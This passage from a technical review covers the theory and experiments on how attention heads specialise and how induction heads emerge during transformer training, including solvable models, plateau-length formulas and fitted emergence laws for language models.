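|---|---|---|---|
| Identical heads | positive, equal | zero | none |
| Heads that differ by fitting noise | positive, equal | zero | positive |
| Specialised heads | positive, equal | opposite signs | positive |

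With a strong enough penalty on large weights, only two phases occur, one in which the heads are identical and one in which they specialise. Below a critical sample complexity, the heads learn the constant feature better with more data but remain identical. Above it, their overlaps with the flipping feature grow continuously from zero in opposite directions, so the transition is second-order.

To test this, the researchers trained the layer with D = 2,000, ten tokens and strengths of 0.1 for the constant feature and 2 for the flipping one. They averaged over ten seeds, each with new data and new random starting weights. The overlaps and errors matched the theory, and training reached the best solution without starting near the teacher's directions, which Cui and colleagues had to do in their experiments. Because the transition is continuous, the old solution becomes unstable at the threshold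 itself, so no barrier holds training back.

With a weak penalty, another phase appears in between. The heads' vectors move apart, but only in directions unrelated to either feature. The heads have fitted chance patterns in the training sequences, much as the hidden units do in Pérez Ortiz and colleagues' memorisation solution. Simulations with D = 6,000 also reproduced this phase, although the replica assumption is least secure when the penalty is weak. Where this phase is the best solution, it delays useful specialisation, so weakening the penalty can increase the amount of data that useful specialisation requires.

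A researcher who compared only the two heads' attention patterns could mistake this phase for specialisation. In the solvable model, one can check by measuring the heads' overlap with the flipping feature, but that requires knowing the feature. In a real model, one has to test what the heads contribute on new data, for instance by removing them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that some heads with readable patterns were dispensable, while some with less readable patterns were critical.

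### Stronger features need less data

In a second version of the task, the amount of every feature varies around zero, so identical heads have no constant feature to follow. When the training set is small, adding data raises the test error because the heads fit noise. With more data, the layer learns the features one at a time, strongest first, in what Catteau and colleagues call a cascade, and each feature has its own second-order transition.

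They tested the theory with two features of strengths 5 and 4, four heads, five tokens and D = 4,000. It again matched the errors and overlaps of layers trained from random starts. When they made both strengths 4, the two thresholds merged and the layer learned both features together.

Weaker features come later because they are harder to tell from noise. The order doesn't come from the path of training, since the calculation concerns the best solution for each amount of data. In principle, a feature of strength ν becomes detectable at a sample complexity of 1/ν², which is 0.04 for strength 5 and 0.0625 for strength 4, or 160 and 250 sequences when D = 4,000. The training answers reveal which token was relevant, so the best possible method only has to find the directions in which those tokens vary more than noise does. The attention layer needs more data than that method.

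### The order of events during training

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) had earlier followed the same kind of layer through online learning. Time here is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. In a simulation with D = 10,000, two heads, and a strength of 2 for both the constant and the flipping feature, the heads began to follow the constant feature together at a time of about 1 and began to split along the flipping feature only at about 10. With the batches and learning rate used, that later time corresponds to 500 updates and five million sequences.

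The first stage takes a time that doesn't depend on D, because the constant feature gives all heads a common push from the start. The second stage has no such push, so it can't happen until small random differences between the starting weights have grown, as in Saad and Solla's soft committee machine. That growth takes a time proportional to ln D. The equations matched individual simulations only when the researchers gave them the measured starting overlaps. A forecaster who doesn't know the features wouldn't have those measurements.

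When all the features vary around zero, the heads also learn them in order of strength during training, but they don't take one feature each. With two features and four heads, two heads first follow the positive version of the stronger feature and two the negative. Each pair then splits the same way on the weaker feature, so the four heads end up with the four combinations of signs. With three features, eight heads learn the eight combinations. No head represents a single feature on its own. With more heads than combinations, the first split can be uneven, and some heads later switch sides, which evens it out.

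*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) reports similar stages in small transformers. The next token in each sequence depends on three groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. After 60 training steps, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. In a simplified version whose heads started exactly alike, the network learned only the first pattern.

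Training on smaller datasets produced fewer stages. With 600 sequences, the model gave little weight to the third group even after it began to overfit. Catteau and colleagues repeated this experiment by training networks to convergence on datasets of different sizes, and the networks trained on larger datasets used more groups. The cascade therefore also occurs when tokens depend on each other and the network predicts the next token, although the data still come from an artificial source with a built-in ranking.

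### One number for data and time

The features appear in the same order whether one increases the data or the training time. Catteau and colleagues show that, in certain limits, the same number sets both thresholds for the first feature. That number, C, measures how steeply the expected loss curves downwards when heads with zero weights begin to separate along the feature. If m is the size of that separation, then close to m = 0

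expected loss = constant − (C/2)m²

For training time, gradient descent with small steps changes m at the rate Cm, so m grows in proportion to e^(Cτ), where τ is time. It starts at about η/√D, where η sets the size of the starting weights. It therefore reaches a visible size at about

τ = (1/C) ln(√D/η)

For the amount of data, the objective consists of the data term, which grows with the sample complexity α, and a penalty of (λ/2)m² on large weights. Together they give

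α × (expected loss) + (λ/2)m² = constant + ½(λ − αC)m²

While λ is larger than αC, the penalty wins and m = 0 is a minimum. Once αC exceeds λ, the minimum becomes a maximum and the heads separate. This is the quadratic-plus-quartic transition described at the start, with λ − αC in the role of r. The threshold is α = λ/C. Dividing each threshold by its own scale gives the same result:

τ / ln(√D/η) = α/λ = 1/C

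A formula for C follows from a constant that Sagitova and colleagues calculated. For softmax attention with H heads, L tokens and a feature of strength ν,

C = ν(L − 1)(L − 2)/(HL³)

The table applies it to two strengths, with two heads, five tokens, D = 5,000, λ = 3 and η = 0.001.

| | Strength 8 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.384 | 0.192 |
| 1/C | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Data threshold, α | 7.8 | 15.6 |
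| Number of training sequences | 39,000 | 78,000 |
| Training time, τ | 29 | 58 |

Catteau and colleagues simulated a strength of 8, with ten runs of online training and five training sets for each amount of data. Both rescaled thresholds were close to the predicted 2.6. Halving the strength doubles both thresholds but quadruples the amount of data needed in principle. Lengthening the sequence from 5 to 50 tokens would raise both thresholds about fivefold.

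The relation would be useful for forecasting because C cancels out. Someone who had measured the data threshold in networks trained to convergence could predict the training time without knowing the feature or its strength. However, the derivation requires several conditions:

- The input dimension D goes to infinity first, and the starting weights then shrink to zero.
- The penalty λ and the sample complexity α are both very large, with a fixed ratio between them. The heads then don't fit noise, which rules out the phase in which they differ without specialising.
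- Only the first feature counts, and there is no constant feature. Once the heads have learned one feature, the curvature along the next one changes.
- Online training takes such small steps that it follows the expected loss, and it has no penalty on large weights.

Catteau and colleagues expect the two rescaled numbers to differ with a weaker penalty or larger steps, though they think the mechanism would be the same. Even when the relation holds, online learning with small steps uses far more sequences than the other kind of training, because it uses each sequence only once.

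The predicted time also becomes exact very slowly. For strength 8 in the table, a run whose starting separation is three times smaller than usual takes 2.9 units longer, or about 10% of the total. With ordinary starting weights (η = 1), the same difference would change the time by 24% at D = 10,000 and still by 16% at D = 1,000,000. Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that the rescaled time becomes the same for every run in the limit. They support this with simulations, including some in which the relevant token is an image of a handwritten digit. Each digit had its own rescaled time, which varied less between runs as the starting weights shrank.

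The relation also depends on the transition being continuous. In a first-order transition like that of Lavie and colleagues' copy head, the specialised solution can become the best one while the old one is still stable. The curvature at the start would then not indicate when the better solution appears. Catteau and colleagues accept that some abrupt changes in training may come from the training dynamics alone, with no matching threshold in the amount of data.

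### Why many heads stay redundant

The task limits how many different roles are useful. Sagitova and colleagues trained layers with eight heads on four features and then removed heads one at a time, starting with the least useful. They could remove about four without much loss. In general, the number they could remove was close to the number of heads minus the number of features.

Softmax cannot switch these spare heads off. Its weights always sum to one, so a head that finds no match still outputs an average of irrelevant tokens. If all five tokens score 0, each gets a weight of 0.2 and the head adds only noise to the layer's output. Even specialised heads have this problem when every feature varies around zero, because the whole signal can then reverse its sign, and a head that matches a signal gives low scores to its opposite. Sagitova and colleagues prove that in this case the error of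 softmax attention cannot fall below a certain level, however strong the signal is. The proof does not cover signals with a constant feature, because all the heads can then align positively with the signal.

One alternative adds a constant to the denominator of softmax. With a constant of e⁵ (about 148), the five weights in this example sum to only 0.03, while a token with a score of 10 among four zeros still gets a weight of 0.99. Another alternative, called Bayes-softmax, normalises the weights across all the heads, so that confident heads count for more. It can reach the lowest achievable error if there are at least as many heads as possible signals. Its heads also learn single features instead of mixtures. In layers trained to detect handwritten digits, softmax heads learned blends of several digits, while Bayes-softmax heads learned distinct ones. Whether a head has a recognisable role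 therefore depends partly on how the network normalises attention.

Redundant heads may do less harm in real transformers, where other weights can filter out some of their output. Sagitova and colleagues also point out that redundant heads do almost no harm in solvable models of in-context linear regression.

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) measured redundancy in GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1,200 attention heads. They trained an on–off switch for each head while keeping the model's weights fixed, and training turned off 729 heads. Perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better, fell from 10.08 to 9.16 on the benchmark used to choose the heads. Removing 729 heads at random raised it to 147.

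However, heads that are redundant for one task can still matter for another. Of 5,540 training passages that the full model could continue word for word from a 32-token prompt, the reduced model reproduced only 473. When the researchers used a different benchmark to choose which heads to remove, they removed 558, and this set differed from the first.

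## How long does training take before attention finds the right token?

A transformer usually starts training with attention spread almost evenly over the sequence. If only one token in 500 matters, that token supplies about 0.2% of a head's output, so the error contains very little information about which token to attend to. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) calculate how long this state lasts in *The emergence of sparse attention*. They suspect that many sudden changes in training come from learning sparse attention, which concentrates on a few tokens.

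### Weights before attention

In the task, each sequence has T tokens, and each token is a list of d Gaussian random numbers with variance 1/d. The correct output is a fixed matrix W* times the last token. The simplified network has one adjustable score for each position and an adjustable matrix W. The scores set the weights in an average of the tokens, and the network multiplies that average by W. It therefore has to learn both to put the weight on the last token and to make W match W*.

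If all the scores start equal and W starts at zero, two numbers describe the whole network throughout training. One is w, the component of W along W*, which starts at 0 and should reach √d. The other is g, the gap between the last token's score and everyone else's. The attention on the last token is

A = 1/(1 + (T − 1)e^(−g))

While A is small, and leaving out the minor effect of noise from the other tokens, gradient descent with small steps gives

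dw/dt = A/√d and dg/dt = Aw/√d

At the start w is zero, so the output is zero wherever the head attends. Changing the attention therefore cannot reduce the error, and g doesn't move. The gradient on w is nonzero from the start, but it is small because A is only 1/T. Once w has grown, attending more to the last token starts to reduce the error. More attention then increases the gradient on w, so w and the attention speed up each other's growth.

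The linear network of Saxe and colleagues has a similar feedback loop, but its waiting time depends on the starting values. Here w gets a constant push, which makes the timing more predictable. Zucchet and colleagues checked this in five runs with T = d = 256, random starting weights and gradient descent on small batches. The runs closely followed the two-variable equations.

### The length of the plateau

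To estimate the escape time, Zucchet and colleagues approximate the equations by straight lines near the starting point. With λ = 1/(T√d), the solution is w = sinh(λt) and g = cosh(λt) − 1. The time for the loss to fall by a fraction ε is then

t = (T√d/2) arcsinh(εT√d) ≈ (T√d/2) ln(2εT√d)

The wait grows as T√d, up to a logarithmic factor. For T = 512 and d = 64, T√d is 4,096. If we take the plateau to end when the loss has fallen by 80%, the formula gives a wait of about 18,000 units of time, where one unit is one update at a learning rate of 1.

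That is about three times too long. The straight-line approximation makes attention grow as 1 + g, when it really grows as e^g. Keeping the exponential, the two equations above give g = w²/2 and

t = T√d × (integral of e^(−u²/2) from 0 to w)

The integral never exceeds √(π/2), or about 1.25, so attention rises sharply after roughly 1.25T√d, with no logarithm. For the same example, this is about 5,100. The law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to simulations of the simplified model, 1.51 T^0.99 d^0.49, gives about 5,600.

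The table uses the corrected formula to show what happens during the wait.

| Share of the wait | w, relative to its final value | Attention on the right token | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.20% | 0% |
| 50% | 8% | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 21% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 32% | 5% | 3% |

### What the optimiser does to the exponents

Zucchet and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant token's position is random and an extra input marks it. The plateau and the sudden drop remained, and power laws still fitted the waiting times well, though with different exponents. For a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, the fitted waiting time is 0.76 T^0.80 d^1.29. The table shows how much longer the plateau becomes when T or d doubles.

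| Network and training | Doubling T | Doubling d |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model, small-step gradient descent | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| One layer, one head, stochastic gradient descent | 2.1 times | 2.7 times |
| One layer, one head, Adam | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |

With stochastic gradient descent, the exponent for sequence length T is almost the same as in the theory. Adam lowers it, and was also almost a hundred times faster on the hardest versions of the task. Keeping the relevant token at the same position in every sequence cut the exponent of T under Adam from 0.58 to 0.29. The number of layers and heads had little effect on either exponent.

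The theory predicts which quantities lengthen the plateau, but predicting its length requires exponents measured with the same optimiser and task. For sequences 16 times longer, the simplified model predicts a plateau about 16 times longer, while the two-layer transformer's law gives a factor of 9. The gap is larger for dimension. When d increases 16-fold, the simplified model gives a factor of 4 and the transformer's law gives 36.

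The theory applies less directly to associative recall, a standard test of in-context learning. The prompt contains pairs of tokens, such as YI AX UR ZY CA, followed by the first token of one pair, Z, and the network has to answer Y. Solving this normally takes an induction head, which requires two sparse attention patterns. In four-layer transformers, the training time needed to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and the vocabulary size to the power 0.79. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes this time nearly five times as long.

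The two patterns formed in a single transition. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent for pairs is so high because each attention layer adds to it, though they didn't test this separately. The exponent for vocabulary may be low because the network only has to copy a token to the output once it has found it.

### Repetition shortens the wait

Repetition can occur within a sequence or across the training set. If the relevant token occurs B times in a sequence, uniform attention already gives it B times the weight, and the predicted plateau is B times shorter. In simulations of the simplified model, the plateau length scaled as B^−0.99. In the two-layer transformer the exponent was −0.80, so four occurrences shortened the plateau by a factor of about 3 instead of the predicted 4.

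Repetition across sequences works less directly. Suppose that with probability p the relevant token is one particular token, the same every time. The network quickly learns what to do with that token, which gives attention an early reason to move, and the better attention then speeds up learning about all other tokens. The predicted plateau is proportional to

T√d/√(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, p = 0.1 shortens the time before attention finds the right token by only 17%, but p = 0.5 cuts it to a quarter. The speedup also appears when the test data contain no repetition.

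In associative recall, repetition within the prompt made the ability emerge up to 4 times sooner on unrepeated test data, and repeating two tokens across the training set made it emerge up to twice as soon. But too much repetition taught the network shortcuts. For example, if the queried token occurs several times in the prompt, the network can answer with the most frequent value without matching tokens. Performance on the training data still improved sooner, but performance on unrepeated data suffered and in some cases recovered only late in training. Even in the simplified model, where overfitting doesn't occur, the advantage is temporary because heavy repetition eventually slows learning.

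A developer who changes how often documents repeat could therefore make a mechanism emerge earlier or later without changing the model or the amount of data. A forecast based only on token count could miss this shift.

### A quadratic law for induction heads

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives how long a complete induction head takes to form. Each prompt contains N item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and the network must output that item's label. The transformer has two attention layers and a linear output layer. It keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the input, and uses one matrix for queries and keys.

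If items, labels and position codes each have D entries, the network has 28D² weights, or 7,168 for D = 16. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can move these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever D and N are. The proof uses the fact that rotating all the items and labels together doesn't change the distribution of the data. The rotation therefore can't change the average gradient either, and very few weight matrices stay the same under all such rotations.

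In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and together they form an induction head:

- The copy strength c makes each label attend to the item before it.
- The match strength m makes the final item attend to the label that carries a copy of the same item.
- The output strength o passes that label on as the answer.

Training only these three gave almost the same loss curve, with the drop slightly earlier. The other 16 evidently don't help the induction head form.

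The three strengths grow in a fixed order. Before any attention pattern exists, the second layer returns an average of the whole prompt. This average contains the right label with a weight of about 1/(2N), so outputting it is slightly better than outputting zero. The output strength obeys do/dt = (1 − o)/N and reaches 1/2 after about 0.7N units of time.

The match strength grows next. Each label already attends a little to its own item, but this signal is of order 1/N, and the effect on the output is of order 1/N again. For large N, once o is close to 1, the equations become

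dm/dt = e^c/(2N²) and dc/dt = me^c/(2N²)

These are the early equations for w and g in the single-token task, with 2N² in place of T√d. The match strength m corresponds to the weights, and the copy strength c to attention. So c = m²/2, and m reaches 1/2 after about 0.96N² and c after about 1.7N². With 100 pairs, the match strength passes 1/2 at roughly 9,700 units of time and the copy strength at 17,200, while the remaining strength passes it at roughly 70. The copy head therefore forms last, although it performs the first step of the mechanism.

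Muşat and colleagues define emergence as the moment when all three strengths exceed 1/2, and prove that this time is proportional to N². But with 100 pairs and c = 1/2, the last label still gives only 0.8% of its attention to the item before it, up from 0.5% at the start. In the same equations, the runaway growth of c comes at about 2.5N², or 25,000 units. Both times scale as N², but a forecast based on the first would be too early by almost a third of the total wait.

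The proof that training stays within 19 dimensions assumes that:

- all weights start at exactly zero;
- each update uses the average gradient over all possible data, so there is no sampling noise;
- the items, labels and position codes have no preferred direction.

The quadratic law needs further assumptions:

- Only c, m and o can change.
- The steps are infinitely small.
- All items, labels and position codes have length one and are perpendicular to each other, which requires D to be at least 2N.
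- The queried item is always the one in the last pair.
- No token can attend to itself.

The measured times agreed with the predicted scaling, but the networks in this test also had only three trainable numbers and perpendicular inputs. The researchers lowered the threshold for c and m to 0.1 to separate their emergence times more clearly. They also found the predicted structure in the weights of a more standard two-layer transformer trained with a variant of Adam. This finding supports the mechanism but doesn't test the timing.

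The closest thing to an independent check of the quadratic law is the exponent of 2.25 in Zucchet and colleagues' associative recall experiments. That is near 2, but Adam changed the exponents considerably in their other task, so the agreement could be partly luck. The quadratic law also doesn't include the measured effect of vocabulary size. It doesn't contradict the L ln²L law for Lavie and colleagues' copy head, because that law concerns the amount of data, not training time.

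### Partial solutions that help or delay

The output strength begins to grow because a crude answer is better than none. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, had earlier found that such a partial solution can determine whether an induction head forms. In Reddy's task, each prompt contains eight item–label pairs, and there are 32 possible labels. Accuracy first rises slowly from 1/32 towards 1/8 as the network learns to guess one of the labels in the prompt, then jumps to 100% just as the attention patterns of an induction head appear.

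Reddy reproduces this with a loss that depends on three numbers: b for attention to the previous token, a for matching, and ξ for the strength of the output. For N pairs and K possible labels,

loss = ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (K − N)e^(−z′))

z = ξ(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N), z′ = ξe^y/(e^y + 2N), y = ae^b/(e^b + N)

The term with z covers confusion with other labels in the prompt, and the term with z′ covers confusion with labels outside it. The previous-token score b affects the loss only through y, and y affects the loss only through z and z′, which are zero as long as ξ is zero.

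At the start, therefore, only ξ has a slope, of size (K − N)/(K(2N + 1)), or 0.044 with 32 labels and eight pairs. As ξ slowly rises, the slopes for a and b grow, until the path reaches what Reddy calls a cliff and both increase rapidly.

If K = N, every label occurs in every prompt, so guessing among the prompt's labels is no better than guessing among all labels. The initial slope is then zero, and the starting point becomes a saddle from which training can lead to either the induction head or a worse solution. When Reddy trained a reduced network with eight labels and eight pairs, only two of six runs learned to use the prompt properly. The full two-layer network also learned reliably only when there were more labels than pairs.

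Reddy chose this loss to capture the main features of the network, leaving out sampling noise and the finite size of the token codes. The loss explains the shape of the curve and correctly predicts the failure at K = N, but it doesn't predict how many updates a real network needs. Muşat and colleagues equate their three strengths with Reddy's three numbers, and provide the derivation from gradient descent that Reddy's model lacks.

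A partial solution can also hold training back. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains with two or three states. They drew a new chain for every sequence, so there was no fixed set of chains to memorise. The networks went through three stages:

1. They gave every state the same probability.
2. They predicted each state according to how often it had occurred in the sequence.
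3. They counted which states had followed the current one, as an induction head does.

The difference between the last two can be large. Suppose A is followed by A 90% of the time, while B is followed by A or B equally often. A then makes up five-sixths of a long sequence, so a network that counts single states gives A an 83% probability after B, when the correct probability is 50%.

Loss fell quickly at the start, stayed nearly flat while the networks counted single states, and fell quickly again when they switched to pairs. To find out whether the middle stage was useful, Edelman and colleagues trained other networks on chains where single counts carry no information. These networks learned to count pairs much sooner, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

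A simplified model, with one matrix for the second layer and a list of weights for how far back the first layer attends, suggests why. The first gradient step moves the second layer towards matching identical states, but makes the first layer favour the current token. The weight for the previous token becomes the largest only at the second step. If the second layer learns slowly, the first stays biased towards the current token, as counting single states requires.

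The calculation predicts that weights for looking back three, five or any other odd number of tokens also grow, although they are useless for the task. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in the first layer of their transformers shortly before the induction head formed. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the analysis gives no formula for the length of the plateau. Their proof that two steps are enough also relies on switching to especially informative chains for the second step.

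When each state depended on the previous two, a transformer with three heads per layer went through four stages and added a count of triples in the last one. Knowing that the data contain simpler patterns is not enough to predict whether a mechanism will appear early or late. In Reddy's task, guessing a label from the prompt trains an output layer that the induction head can use, but in the Markov chains, counting single states pushes the first layer towards the wrong token. A forecaster would need to know which parts of the simple solution the full mechanism can reuse.

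### Learning where to look and what to compute

Many tasks require a transformer to find an instruction and then carry it out. In *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model*, Forner, Kühn and colleagues (2026) solve a case where it must do this repeatedly. The prompt lists L actions and a starting state. Each action is a permutation, a rule that sends each of N states to one of the N, with no two going to the same state. The network writes down the state after each action, so it reaches its final answer in L steps.

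The solvable transformer has one block. Its attention head can learn only how far back to look for the next action, and a separate logic module has one trainable matrix for each of G possible permutations. Three order parameters describe training. A is the attention on the correct action, R measures how well each matrix matches its own permutation, and S measures how much it resembles the others. For large N and G, they obey

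dR/dt = ηu(A + (1 − A)/G)

dS/dt = ηu(1 − A)/G

dA/dt = ηuκL·A(1 − A)(R − S)

Here η is the learning rate, u is the probability the network gives to wrong answers, and κ is a constant set by the position code and the scale of the starting weights.

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that R − S grows at the rate ηuA, so R pulls ahead of S only slowly while attention is poor. Attention, in turn, cannot improve until R exceeds S. At first the head mixes all the actions together, so each matrix learns a blend of permutations and R and S rise together. Then A climbs rapidly towards 1, R follows, and S levels off. As in the single-token task, the model starts learning what to compute before it learns where to look.

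The equations closely matched the average of 100 simulated runs for all three order parameters. They use quantities fixed before training, so they predict numerically when attention finds the right token. This prediction depends on a design that separates finding the action from applying it, uses fixed token codes, and supplies the correct previous state during training. Forner and colleagues present their work as a model of one mechanism, not of reasoning in full-scale language models.

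Predicting the accuracy of the final answer takes another step. If each step is right with probability ρ, and errors are equally likely to lead to any wrong state, the final accuracy is approximately

((N − 1)/N) × ((Nρ − 1)/(N − 1))^L + 1/N

With ten states and 20 steps, raising single-step accuracy from 80% to 90% lifts final accuracy only from 11% to 19%. Raising single-step accuracy to 99% lifts final accuracy to 82%. Much of the suddenness therefore comes from requiring a long chain of correct steps.

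To calculate ρ, Forner and colleagues assume that the network's output scores follow Gaussian distributions whose spread stays at its initial value. In the simulations the spread grew, which made errors more common than predicted, and the final accuracy rose slightly later than predicted. The theory matches the shape of the rise, but its timing is less accurate than its predictions for the order parameters because even small errors in ρ compound over L steps.

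## Do the predictions hold for language models trained on real text?

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly and early, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (1 to 3 billion in a series of small models). Much of the interest in solvable models of attention goes back to this observation.

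The models became better at using context during the same period of training. Before it, their loss was less than 0.15 lower on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 lower, which means that the models gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability they gave the correct 50th token, on a geometric average.

In one experiment, they altered the attention heads so that each token's key, the part that other tokens match against, could include the previous token. With this change, an induction head no longer needs a separate copy head. One-layer models, which normally never form induction heads, now formed them, and two-layer models formed them sooner. This fits Muşat and colleagues' equations, in which the copy head forms last.

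The timing was less precise for large models. Olsson and colleagues saved these models only each time the number of training updates doubled, so they could date an event only to within a factor of two.

### A law for the emergence time

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula to predict, before training starts, when induction heads will emerge. They trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters with the GPT-2 design on a billion tokens of English web text, saving 30 checkpoints per run, closely spaced at the start. They also used public checkpoints of six Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

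Aoyama and colleagues detected induction heads by feeding each checkpoint a random sequence of 50 tokens twice in a row. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. A perfect induction head scores 1. They fitted three straight lines to the best head's score over training and defined the emergence time as the point where the first two lines meet, which is when the score starts to rise.

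The emergence time depended on the batch size B (the number of sequences in each update) and the context length C (the number of tokens in each sequence). The fitted law for the number of updates is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the denominator is 2.79 × 73.5, or 205, so induction heads should start to form after about 2,800 updates. Each update contains 16 × 1,024 tokens, for a total of 46 million. Olsson and colleagues reported billions, mainly because their updates contained far more tokens.

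Model size had no significant effect on emergence time, so Aoyama and colleagues left it out of the law. But within their estimate's margin of error, emergence time could still nearly double or nearly halve as models grow from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

### What the law had already seen

The law's predictions correlate at 0.986 with the observed emergence points when both are measured in tokens, which are the updates multiplied by B and C. But the number of tokens per update is known in advance and ranges from about 500 to 2 million, so even a rule that always predicted the same number of updates would produce token counts that correlate with the observed ones.

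The correlation also covers the same 35 models that Aoyama and colleagues used to fit the law. The held-out evidence comes from a five-fold cross-validation, in which they fitted the law to 28 models at a time and predicted the other seven. The law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the held-out models. This is a good result, but the test mostly measures interpolation between settings already used in the fit. For instance, all six Pythia models share one batch size and context length, so predicting one from the others is easy.

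Aoyama and colleagues also repeated six settings with two more random seeds each. The table compares the averages over three seeds with the law.

| Batch size | Context length | Updates, from the law | Updates, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

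The individual errors are modest, and results varied little between seeds. But the measured times level off while the power law's predictions keep falling. The law predicts that going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens of context will cut the number of updates before emergence by 35%, but the measured cut was 11%. For going from a batch of 128 to 512, it predicts a 40% cut, but the measured cut was 16%. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so it can't capture this flattening and will probably predict emergence too early for larger batches and longer contexts.

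Olsson and colleagues' small models provide a rough outside check. They were trained with contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens, or 128 sequences, per update. The law predicts the change after about 360 updates, or 375 million tokens, but it was observed at 1 to 3 billion tokens, so the forecast is too early by a factor of about three to eight. Part of the gap may come from the learning rate, which did not reach its full value until 1.5 billion tokens. The law has no term for the learning rate, although the waiting time in the solvable models of training is inversely proportional to it.

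Equations that follow the average gradient, such as Muşat and colleagues', leave out sampling noise, so batch size has no effect on the number of updates they predict for the mechanism to emerge. If only the total number of examples mattered, doubling the batch would halve the number of updates. The measured effect lies between these two cases, and it shrinks as batches grow and the noise averages out. The noise-free equations should therefore describe training with large batches better than training with small ones.

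### Why longer contexts help here and hurt in the solvable models

Longer contexts delay induction heads in the solvable models and in Zucchet and colleagues' associative recall experiments. Under Muşat and colleagues' quadratic law, doubling the number of pairs in the prompt quadruples the time until the heads form. Under Aoyama and colleagues' law, however, doubling the context length reduces the number of updates needed by about a third.

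They explain the conflict by pointing out that a longer context changes three things in ordinary text:

- Each update contains more tokens, and the model learns from a prediction at every one of them.
- Repeated word pairs become more common. In their web text, copying what followed the last occurrence of a token gives the right answer at about 1% of positions in a 64-token context and about 6% in a 1,024-token context.
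- The right token becomes harder to find, because it may be further away and has more competitors.

The solvable tasks have one question per sequence and a fixed amount of repetition, so they isolate the third effect. In real text, the first two effects outweigh it over most of the range Aoyama and colleagues tested.

The conflict partly disappears if one counts tokens instead of updates. The law then becomes

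tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the context now increases the requirement by 30%. The solvable models also predict an increase, but a far larger one. There are also signs that the third effect eventually outweighs the other two. In runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, heads appeared to form later at the longest contexts, even when measured in updates. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the benefits of extra tokens and extra repetition run out while retrieval keeps getting harder. They call this explanation plausible but do not claim to have shown it.

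These results don't refute the quadratic law, which concerns prompts of a particular kind. They do show that a variable such as context length can mean something different in a solvable model than in real training. A forecaster who applied the law to text would have predicted that emergence would take more updates, when it took fewer. Applying the law correctly would require knowing how context length affects the number of predictions per update and the amount of repetition, neither of which appears in the theory.

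### How much repetition is enough?

Aoyama and colleagues also asked whether induction heads form at all. They describe a text by two numbers, frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four repeats, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

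They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real text, set both numbers to chosen values and trained 60 models, one for each combination. Induction heads formed on one side of a clear boundary:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At this boundary, the fitted prefix-matching score of the best head is one half. Reaching it requires a reliability of 0.37 when the frequency is 0.1, and 0.20 when the frequency is 0.5. Reliability matters more than frequency. Heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5, but not with a frequency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.1, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs.

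Near the boundary, other properties of the data also mattered. In fully artificial languages with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only if a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and the tokens fell into categories whose members behave alike.

However, the boundary does not hold for natural text. A 64-token stretch of the web text has an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07. At that frequency, the formula requires a reliability of 0.30 for induction heads to form, yet they did form in models trained on this text with 64-token contexts. Even at 1,024 tokens, the average reliability is 0.14, which is below the boundary. This is probably because natural text concentrates its repetition in certain documents, while the artificial text spreads it evenly. Averages over natural text therefore poorly describe the passages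 from which the model learns to copy.

### Removing and repeating training data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) identified such passages for four Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, focusing on the period when induction heads form. For each training sequence in that period, they estimated how much giving it extra weight would strengthen one chosen head's copying behaviour. The most influential tenth of the sequences accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of these sequences were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX source and meaningless strings of repeated characters.

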